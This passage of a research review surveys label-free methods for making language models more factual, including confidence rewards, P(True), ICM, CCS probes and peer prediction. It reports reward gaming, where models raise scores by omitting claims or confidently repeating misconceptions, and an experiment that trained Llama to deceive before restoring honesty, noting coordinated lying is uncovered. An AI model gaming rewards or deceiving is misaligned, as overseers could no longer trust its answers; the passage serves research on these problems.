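The labels in these experiments are not purely the model's own. Llama 1 wrote all the texts and supplied all the confidence scores, even for training Llama 2, so only the Llama 1 runs are strictly self-labelled. GPT-3.5 also helped with the claims and questions. Tian and colleagues tried a cheaper version without GPT-3.5, in which the model resampled the names and other key terms in its own text. In biographies, 69.3% of facts were then correct, compared with 84.0% when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. On medical answers, both versions scored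 67.3%.

They also tried replacing the share of the largest group with semantic entropy, which takes all the groups into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers, semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and a higher value means more uncertainty. Suppose 15 of 20 answers are "Paris". If the other five are all "Shanghai", the entropy is 0.56, and if they are five different cities, it is 0.96, though the largest group's share is 75% in both cases. Neither measure was consistently better. Using entropy gave a lower share of correct facts in biographies (81.0% against 84.0%) and a higher one in medical answers (71.1% against 67.3%).

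FActScore provided the training labels for the Wikipedia version and the test scores for both versions, so the Wikipedia version might have learned to exploit FActScore's quirks. To check, Tian and colleagues hired people to fact-check texts from Llama 1. The fact-checkers rated 58.2% of the facts in biographies correct after SFT and 84.6% after training on Wikipedia labels, so that improvement is real. The confidence version had less opportunity to exploit FActScore, but nobody fact-checked its texts, so the only evidence for its gains is automatic scoring.

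### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A more direct approach is to show the model the claim and ask whether it is true. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). This deals with the flautist problem, since the model judges "flute" directly and can give it a low score.

The rest of the method is similar. The model writes 30 texts for each prompt, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and writes the questions, and the texts are ranked by the average P(True) of their claims. For Llama 2, the top half became preferred texts and the bottom half rejected ones, which gives up to 225 pairs per prompt for DPO.

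Zhang and colleagues found that the model was overconfident in these judgements, so they added SK-Tuning (self-knowledge tuning). They took 49,862 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions, and had the model answer each one 30 times. A separate language model compared every answer with the official one. They trained the original model to judge matching answers "true" and the rest "false". The loss is −log σ(log π(r₊) − log π(r₋)), where r₊ is the right verdict and r₋ the wrong one, which has the same form as the DPO loss without the reference model.

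This makes 2,470,860 training examples, all labelled with the help of an answer key. The paper's conclusion describes the framework as needing no external knowledge or human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with that number. Fortunately, Zhang and colleagues also ran the method without SK-Tuning, so it is possible to see what the model's unaided judgement achieves. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

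| Source of the labels | Truthful on TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.4% | 39.0% | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| The model's P(True) | 44.5% | 41.1% | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| P(True) after SK-Tuning | 55.1% | 53.4% | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

Training Llama 2 on its own unaided judgement, P(True), made it about six points less truthful. The combined score for truthful and informative answers still rose, because the original model gave more uninformative answers, which count as truthful. Two other ways of ranking answers without an answer key had the same effect. Preferring the largest group of equivalent answers lowered truthfulness to 44.4%, and letting GPT-3.5 pick the most consistent answer lowered it to 44.7%. Llama 1 started at 30.4% and improved with all three methods, reaching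 42.9% with P(True).

SK-Tuning reversed the loss for Llama 2 and produced the best biographies, but errors per biography rose from 12.65 before training to 14.44. The biographies had become longer, and the number of correct facts grew faster than the number of errors.

On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, training with SK-Tuned labels raised Llama 2's accuracy from 28.9% to 44.1%. The SK-Tuned judge that produced those labels picked the right option about 44.0% of the time, so DPO mostly passed on what the judge had learned from the answer key. Without SK-Tuning, the judge picked the right option 32.6% of the time, but a model trained on its labels reached 43.2%. Part of the gain over the untrained model may come from a change in scoring. The appendix describes choosing the option with the highest P(True), whereas the untrained model's score compares the probabilities of the answers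 themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also re-ran FactTune-MC and found a much smaller effect than Tian and colleagues had. FActScore rose from 40.5% to 42.7%, but errors per biography increased from 12.65 to 16.16. They suggest the cause was their small training set, which covered 50 people instead of 296. Another likely reason is the choice of people, because a model's confidence is not much use for choosing between ten guesses about someone obscure. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people, whereas Zhang and colleagues included some so obscure that GPT-4 could not provide any information about them.

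### Confident misconceptions

The main weakness of confidence as a label is that a model can be confident and wrong. If 16 of 20 answers repeat the superstition about smashed mirrors, that answer scores 0.80, and training makes the model more likely to give it. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the false answers that Llama 2 still gave after they applied their full method. Superstitions, such as the belief that meeting a black cat brings bad luck, were among the main types. Another type came from questions with a false premise. When asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, the model named the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, although the paper was fraudulent.

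*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly confidence fails on such questions. It used the same score as Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, in which 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. For the small model Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary tests of science, common sense and fact-checking, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Across four models on TruthfulQA, P(True) ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 and semantic entropy from 0.55 to 0.60.

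Zhang and colleagues' own results support this. Llama 2's unaided judgement scored 0.80 on a common-sense test but 0.51 on TruthfulQA, little better than chance. SK-Tuning raised the TruthfulQA score only to 0.59, even with all those official answers. Llama 2's poor judgement on TruthfulQA probably explains why it became less truthful when it trained on that judgement.

The models do contain information that separates misconceptions from facts. Cho and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. In the same four models, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on TruthfulQA. But they were trained on TruthfulQA's true and false labels, and they did not work well on other datasets. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary tests, depending on the model.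 Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. All these tests used ready-made answers, so they don't show how well a probe would classify answers that a model wrote itself.

### Gaining accuracy by saying less

The flautist example showed how an average rewards leaving things out. Li, Wang and colleagues report a severe case in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they tested training Qwen2.5-14B on P(True). On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, precision (the share of claims that are correct) rose from 68.5% to 71.8%. Recall, which measures how many correct facts an answer supplies against a target of 64, fell from 61.4% to 23.2%. An automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers in only 9% of comparisons.

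The problem also occurs with labels the model didn't make itself. Li and colleagues' own method scores claims with a separate model trained on claims checked against Wikipedia. When they used this score as the only measure of factual quality, precision on another set of long answers rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. Adding a reward for covering a checklist of verified facts raised recall to 68.1% and lowered precision to 55.2%.

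Another remedy is to add up the scores of the claims instead of averaging them, as Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues do in their method, ACPO. The model writes 30 answers to a question, and each sentence counts as one fact. A small program clusters sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence that shares a cluster with another sentence and loses one point for each sentence that stands alone. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred text, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected text.

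ACPO needs no help from GPT-3.5 and is far cheaper. Scoring the answers to one question takes about 3 seconds, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims. It also separates the two ways in which a text can become more accurate, as these results for biographies show:

| Model | Share correct | Claims per biography | Correct claims (approx.) | Errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
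| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% → 58.0% | 61 → 68 | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 41.7% → 51.8% | 88 → 67 | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

Llama 3 wrote more and became slightly more accurate, but it made no fewer errors. Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, wrote less, and most of what it left out was errors. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. Phi-3 had three unrepeated clusters for every repeated one, while Llama 3 had 1.8. Each extra sentence was therefore more likely to lose a point for Phi-3 than for Llama 3, so Phi-3's preferred texts tended to be short.

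Brevity alone does not explain Phi-3's gain. When the researchers trained it simply to prefer its shortest answers, it wrote about 11 claims per biography, and only 42.8% were correct. ACPO did better than FactAlign, which uses labels from Wikipedia, in three of four comparisons. After a second round of ACPO, Phi-3's answers were more consistent by the method's own measure, but the share of correct claims fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

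*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) makes the trade-off between accuracy and coverage explicit by setting a fixed penalty, ε, for each claim in a text. Each claim adds z − ε to the reward, where z is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is false. A claim with probability p of being correct therefore adds p − ε on average, so including it raises the expected reward whenever p is greater than ε. With ε set at 0.3, for example, the birth year in the Yo-Yo Ma example would be worth stating at 55% confidence, whereas an average would have favoured leaving it out. This reward still needs an outside source of truth, because z comes from correctness labels.

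### Confidence as a reward

Most of the newer methods use reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those with high rewards. Intuitor, which researchers first tried mainly on mathematics, uses the model's confidence in its own output as the reward. When Li and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, FActScore rose from 48.7% to 52.7%. On LongFact, precision rose from 76.0% to 77.4% and recall hardly moved (40.3% to 39.7%). The gain is modest, but Intuitor avoided the collapse in recall that P(True) caused.

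A model can also earn this kind of reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) guards against this with a second reward that the model receives only if its answer matches the official one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also combines agreement between sampled answers with a check against known answers. It trains the model so that right answers cluster together and wrong ones scatter. Agreement then becomes a better guide to whether an answer is right, but the training depends on labels that the model did not make.

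*FAITH* (2026) tests what confidence adds on Llama 3 8B when the official answers are available. A reward based only on correctness raised precision by 0.70 points and truthfulness by 0.44 points over SFT. A reward that also used the model's uncertainty raised them by 1.52 and 1.15 points. Uncertainty helped, but both gains are small.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a second model's confidence instead of the official answers. The reward is the average log-probability that the second model assigns to the first model's answer. The first model can no longer raise its reward just by agreeing with itself, but it could still earn a high reward for a misconception that both models learned from the same kind of text.

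### Reading confidence from inside the model

Probes can also supply the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. One pair of probes finds factual claims in a text and estimates which are false. The model then decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct each suspect claim, and another pair of probes scores the result to give the reward. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training cannot fool them by disguising its own activations.

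Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but most of the reduction came from the system around the trained model. The model on its own made 10% fewer. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote led it to make fewer false claims in what followed, which accounted for another 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim and kept the best.

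The 10% is still worth having, because the model made almost as many claims per text after training (63.4) as before (63.6). Using the probes to choose among 256 candidate corrections also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own written ratings.

These rewards are cheap, but the probes that produce them were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model with access to web search, rather than on self-generated labels. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes. Gemini also graded the final results, with much the same prompts and tools, so any consistent mistakes it makes would affect both the training and the test.

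Probe scores can also reflect consistency with earlier turns rather than correctness. *PAIR* (2026) studies systems that work through a task in several turns, where an early mistake can carry over into later turns. Its test compares turns that repair an earlier mistake with turns that are wrong because they stay consistent with it. Three probes that read the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it passes from layer to layer, performed at or below chance and tended to score the consistent mistake above the repair. Probes that read the model's attention, which governs how it draws on earlier text, were more reliable. Using the hidden-state probes as a reward would have trained the model to stay consistent with its mistakes instead of repairing them.

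## Can a model find the truth by making its labels agree with one another?

Scoring claims one at a time does little to correct a false claim that the model confidently rates as true. Another approach is to label many claims together and look for the true/false labels that fit together best. The hope is that true claims support one another, while false ones conflict with other things the model has learned.

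The best-known method of this kind is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to judge TruthfulQA answers almost as accurately from ICM's labels as from the true labels. Later work has found that the true labels probably leaked into this experiment, and that labels can agree with one another for reasons other than truth.

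### How ICM scores a set of labels

Each claim consists of a question and one proposed answer, and it needs a label of true or false. ICM gives a whole set of labelled claims, D, a single score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds the logarithms of the probabilities. I(D) is the number of contradictions under a rule that a person supplies, such as "two different answers cannot both be true". The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions, and Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

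Their own illustration has four claims about which behaviour is more harmless. Here is a version about luck, with invented probabilities:

1. Smashing a mirror brings bad luck.
2. Smashing a mirror has no effect on luck.
3. Meeting a black cat brings bad luck.
4. Meeting a black cat has no effect on luck.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4.

| Labelling | Labels 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
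|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | F, T, F, T | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Superstitions | T, F, T, F | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| Mixture | F, T, T, F | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| Everything true | T, T, T, T | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |

The mixture scores badly because a model that is shown the mirror superstition labelled false will predict the same label for the cat superstition. Labelling everything true is as predictable as labelling by the facts, and it scores lower only because of its contradictions. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so two pairs give 4.) If the "everything true" labels each had a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9, they would score −14.3, the highest of the three. The penalty for contradictions is small when α is 50, which is probably why ICM also repairs contradictions directly.

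The superstitious labelling gets every claim wrong but scores far better than the mixture, which gets half of them right. The factual labelling scores higher than the superstitious one only because the example assumes that its labels are slightly more predictable to the model. If the 0.9 and the 0.8 were swapped, ICM would select the superstitious labelling.

### How the search works

Even 100 claims have more possible labellings than any computer could try, so ICM searches for a good one step by step. It starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. At each step it picks another claim, preferring unlabelled ones that share a question with claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the current labels. If the new label contradicts another claim's label, ICM tries each permitted pair of labels for the two claims and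 keeps the pair with the highest score.

ICM keeps the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by some amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T starts at 10 and gradually drops. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step but only about 2% at the thousandth. The search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels early on, and it becomes stricter later. It can also correct an early mistake by returning to a claim and changing its label. On TruthfulQA, the search took about 2.5 steps per claim.

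The final step is SFT on the labels that the search found.

### What it achieved on TruthfulQA

Wen and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into a judging task, with 2,560 claims for training and 1,000 for testing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | about 60% |
| CCS, an older method without labels | 63.0% |
| SFT on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| SFT on ICM's labels | 90.9% |
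| SFT on the true labels | 92.0% |

With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the results fell somewhat further below those from training on true labels. These scores measure how well a model judges ready-made answers, so they are not comparable with GRATH's MC1 scores and do not show that the model writes fewer falsehoods.

A model that judges replies well can supply the reward for training a model to write them, and Wen and colleagues tried this with Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label the more helpful, harmless and honest reply in each of 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The results had no separate category for factual truthfulness.

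Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code.

They also tested whether ICM depends on good initial labels by making all of them wrong for Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA. Accuracy dropped moderately, but the search did not fail. In another test, the model learned much more from ICM's labels than from randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. They attribute this to ICM's labels being closer to the model's own understanding of the task, even where the labels are wrong.

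ICM failed on a task designed to defeat it. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. They asked Llama only which poem was better, and ICM's labels led to accuracy no better than guessing. Coherence can only bring out a concept that the model already connects with the task, which researchers call a salient concept. ICM can therefore find the truth only if truth is the concept that the model connects with the words "this claim is true".

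A person also still has to describe the task, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*. They list long texts as another limitation, because the labelled examples must all fit into one prompt. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they avoided this limit with a variant that splits the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all the parts except one, and has that copy relabel the remaining part.

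### How the consistency rule leaks the true labels

The rule that two different answers cannot both be true does not suit TruthfulQA, where a question can have several true answers. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) explains that in ICM's TruthfulQA data, two answers to a question must instead get the same label if their true labels match, and different labels if not.

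This rule depends on the answer key to show the model which answers must share a label, though not which answers are true. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. Several of the listed answers are false, so the rule forces the model to label them all true or all false. If the model is sure that one is false and has no idea about the others, it labels them all correctly. The answers also contradict one another, so calling them all true looks incoherent. Even a model that knew no geography could then pick the correct option.

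The leak helps even when no answer is obvious. Suppose a model judges single answers correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent. Given the information that five answers share a label, it can take the majority of its five judgements and be right 84% of the time.

Nobody has measured how much of the 90.9% comes from the leak. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, so the leak is unlikely to account for most of the gain. But the leak makes the comparison with GPT-4o less impressive. GPT-4o labeled each claim by majority vote over ten attempts at that claim alone, so it apparently had no information about which answers belonged together.

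### Simpler methods and a failed reproduction

Shrivastava and colleagues also asked which parts of ICM do the work. They built several cheaper methods that leave out the search for mutual predictability:

- **Random examples.** The prompt contains a few claims with random labels. On TruthfulQA, four such examples raised accuracy by about 13 points over a prompt with none, presumably because they show the model what kind of answer to give.
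- **Bootstrapping.** The model labels some claims, and those labels become the examples in the next prompt. Each round on TruthfulQA brought accuracy closer to what true labels achieve in a prompt.
- **Confident bootstrapping.** Only the model's most confident labels go into the next prompt. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after more.
- **Consistency alone.** The model labels every claim without examples, and a program settles contradictions in favour of the most confident label. SFT on these labels nearly matched true labels on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Alpaca (pairs of assistant replies), but not on TruthfulQA.

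So matching a few thousand true labels is not very hard on GSM8K and Alpaca. The original experiments also understated the untrained model's accuracy, because their prompts ended with a space, after which Llama tends to predict a number. In one example from the post, Llama continues "The capital of France is " with text about a distance in kilometres. Removing the space raised the untrained model's accuracy a little and the random-example method's accuracy by more.

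Shrivastava and colleagues had difficulty reproducing ICM itself. They ran the official code on Alpaca, using settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On a task of guessing an author's gender, it rose to 65%, then slowly fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at the peak would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues did not report a new ICM run on TruthfulQA, so the 90.9% remains the original team's result.

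ICM also takes a lot of computation, because every step scores the whole set of labels again. Labelling ten times as many claims takes about a hundred times as much computation. With the 70B model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end graphics cards, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The simple methods mostly gained nothing from larger training sets. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many training examples as Wen and colleagues used, and SFT on true labels gained about 10 points from the extra data. Some of the simple methods instead fell to about 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within two passes through the data. In those runs, the model kept writing new labels as it trained, so its errors could feed into the next labels. Keeping the labels fixed during training prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. ICM might do better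 on large sets, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not test it on them.

### Other features can be just as coherent

The superstitious labelling in the example illustrates a general objection that predates ICM. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised it in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* against contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method whose 63.0% score is given above.

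CCS looks for truth in a model's internal activations. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the activations for each text and returns a probability that the text is true, p₊ for the first and p₋ for the second. CCS trains the probe to make this quantity small:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the texts a probability of 0. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.1, the total is 0 + 0.01. True labels are needed only afterwards, to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

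Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy this formula perfectly. For example, a probe could return p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments.

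In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. When the researchers randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes had learned to tell which word was there. In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the answer.

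A subtler version of the prompt left out Alice's opinion of the text and described her as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, while two other label-free methods mostly gave the right ones.

On TruthfulQA, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and improved with instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. A method that had found the model's knowledge should not depend on such instructions.

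Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the answer to this objection. Labels based on "Banana" and "Shed" would be hard to predict from the meaning of the claims. But Farquhar and colleagues expected more sophisticated methods to have a related problem. A model that predicts text well must represent what many different people believe, including political groups and superstitious people, and those beliefs are consistent too. In a forum post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a 70% chance that consistency methods in general would not be directly useful for alignment, and a chance of over 95% that CCS would not be.

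### Coherence can bring out a point of view

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to recover points of view on purpose. They named a country or political group and had ICM label survey answers as that group would. They then put the labelled answers in a prompt and asked Llama 3.1 70B to predict the group's other answers. On a survey of many countries, the model was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with labels from the real survey. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

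These results are some evidence that ICM works outside the original experiments, though Feng worked on those too. They also support Farquhar and colleagues' point, since the same search finds a Democrat's opinions or a Republican's depending on the prompt. It finds the truth only if the word "true" leads it to the facts rather than to what people commonly believe.

Mahbub and colleagues repeated the comparison with scrambled labels of equal accuracy, which did about eight points worse than ICM's labels on both surveys. Models evidently generalize better from labels that form a pattern. This helps when the pattern matches the truth, but models would presumably also generalize well from a coherent set of misconceptions.

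ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made those for Brazil worse. The small model OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM's labels than with no examples on three of four datasets. For groups that the model represented poorly, human labels on the questions with the least predictable answers helped more than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions. A similar approach could make good use of a few human fact-checks, but it would probably miss the misconceptions the model is sure of.

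In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how coherent errors fare in initial training by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the share of probability that went to the correct solution, where 50% means no preference. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, though it fell below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were shorter. The result depends on the false rule, since a different one that changed only the first multiplication left the correct solution with 55.6%. Still, training to predict text does not reliably favour truth over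 a consistent falsehood.

A theory by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) leads to a similar conclusion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that methods using no labels get their supervision from pre-training. It measures coherence as the joint log-probability of all the labels, with the model predicting each label given the ones before it. ICM uses a closely related measure. The theory considers learners that combine some true labels with a preference for labellings that are probable under a given model. The worst-case guarantee is best when that model is as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers, and a pre-trained language model is usually the closest available.

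This guarantee assumes that the learner has some true labels. For learning without any, as ICM does, they offer a conjecture. The theory also implies that results will be poor wherever the pre-trained model is a bad guide to the truth, as it may be on questions about common myths.

### Tests in which truth has competition

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test data are too favourable, because truth is the most salient feature, about half the claims are true, and every claim has a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The methods included bootstrapping, CCS and PCA, which takes the direction in which the activations for paired texts differ most. They also tried a probe trained with true labels on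 the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

**Competing features.** Some tests used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. In the sycophancy test, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

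The LIAR dataset, which contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, is closer to everyday factual claims. Canavan and colleagues used labels for the statements' political leaning that were uncorrelated with factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception was a group of methods that combined many PCA probes.

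A competent model's answers are mostly right, so the data it labels will often be unbalanced, with more true claims than false ones. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS and PCA probes only on correct GSM8K solutions, the probes became significantly worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. To the researchers' surprise, probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as usual or better.

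They also tested whether the methods could recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sequences that were 99% or 100% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, no method that learned from those sequences scored above 0.75. The probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 with the 70B model but 0.67 with the 8B model. In a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues note that scores were low even with balanced data, because of distracting features such as length.

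**Questions with no factual answer.** The third kind of test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, for example on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the mathematics very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A perfect method would approach 100%, and one that treated both kinds of claim alike would get 50%. Every method that lacked true labels for the task stayed below 60%. Bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

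These tests covered prompting and probes but not fine-tuning, and they used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less computation. A model trained on ICM's labels might therefore resist some of these distractions better. Mixing mathematics with politics is also artificial, and some methods just learned to tell the two subjects apart. But the label-free probes had an advantage, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which end of each probe meant "true". Someone without a key would have to guess.

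### Partial remedies and silent failure

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in case truth was one of the less prominent features. Each probe's vote counted for or against a claim depending on whether the probe agreed with the rest. The second was to add easy examples with true labels. They either trained a CCS probe on both kinds of data or gave more weight to the probes that did best on the easy examples.

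Both methods sometimes helped. On LIAR, combining PCA probes overcame the influence of political leaning. It failed on a set of comments from news sites. The prompt there asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the labels followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. No method did well on all the tests.

Developers might not notice such a failure, because labels that follow political leaning can be as consistent and confident as labels that follow the truth. Telling them apart requires an answer key, and methods like ICM are most useful where none exists. A failure there could go unnoticed until it caused visible harm. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data that has known answers and shares the expected difficulties, but they add that good results on such tests would not guarantee success elsewhere.

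In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (October 2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues describe a newer method that deals with one cause of unreliable labels, the wording of the instruction. They trained a probe on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", and it scored 0.815 on the same scale. When they changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the score fell to 0.650.

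To fix this, the researchers recorded the model's activations as it judged the same answer under different instructions. The activations differed mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which the researchers removed from the probe. The probe's score on the reversed question rose to 0.802, even though the researchers had not used reversed questions about correctness to find those directions. The activations still contained the model's judgement when its stated verdict had become unreliable.

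The directions come from unlabelled data, but Jang and colleagues fitted the main probe with true labels, so their method does not replace ICM. The method removes the effects of how the model has to express its answer, but it offers no obvious protection against a professor's opinion or a political slant that could affect the judgement itself.

### Using other models' answers as a check

Peer prediction looks for agreement between several models instead of within one. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it for language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The second model earns the difference between the two log-probabilities:

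score = log p(target's answer | source's answer) − log p(target's answer)

The source is the model whose answer is scored, and the target is the model whose answer the expert predicts. Suppose the expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2. If seeing the source's answer raises this to 0.5, the source's score is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the source's answer is misleading and lowers it to 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. The expert only needs to model how answers relate to one another, so it can do this without the right answer.

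Qiu, Carroll and Allen first trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive, and scored them with an expert of 135 million parameters. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs with DPO, which restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Scoring with the expert worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

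The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that had not learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can restore honest answers, but not that it makes an ordinary model more accurate.

The theory has the same limit. It proves that honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. Honest here means reporting what the model believes, whether or not it is true, so a superstition that all the models share can still earn a good score.

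The proof also assumes that the models and the expert start with the same expectations about how answers relate. A second result relaxes this assumption if there are many participants and experts drawn from the same varied population. Neither result covers models that lie in a coordinated way.

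## Can the model also write the questions, and learn when to decline?

Nearly every method so far starts from questions that people wrote or chose. GRATH took its questions from science exams, and ICM labelled answers to TruthfulQA. The choice matters because training can only correct mistakes that the questions bring up. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) found in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* that small models make most of their errors on rare subjects. When they divided questions into four groups by how well known the subject was, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an error rate of 89% in the worst group and 32% in the best. A training set about famous people and places would miss most of those errors.

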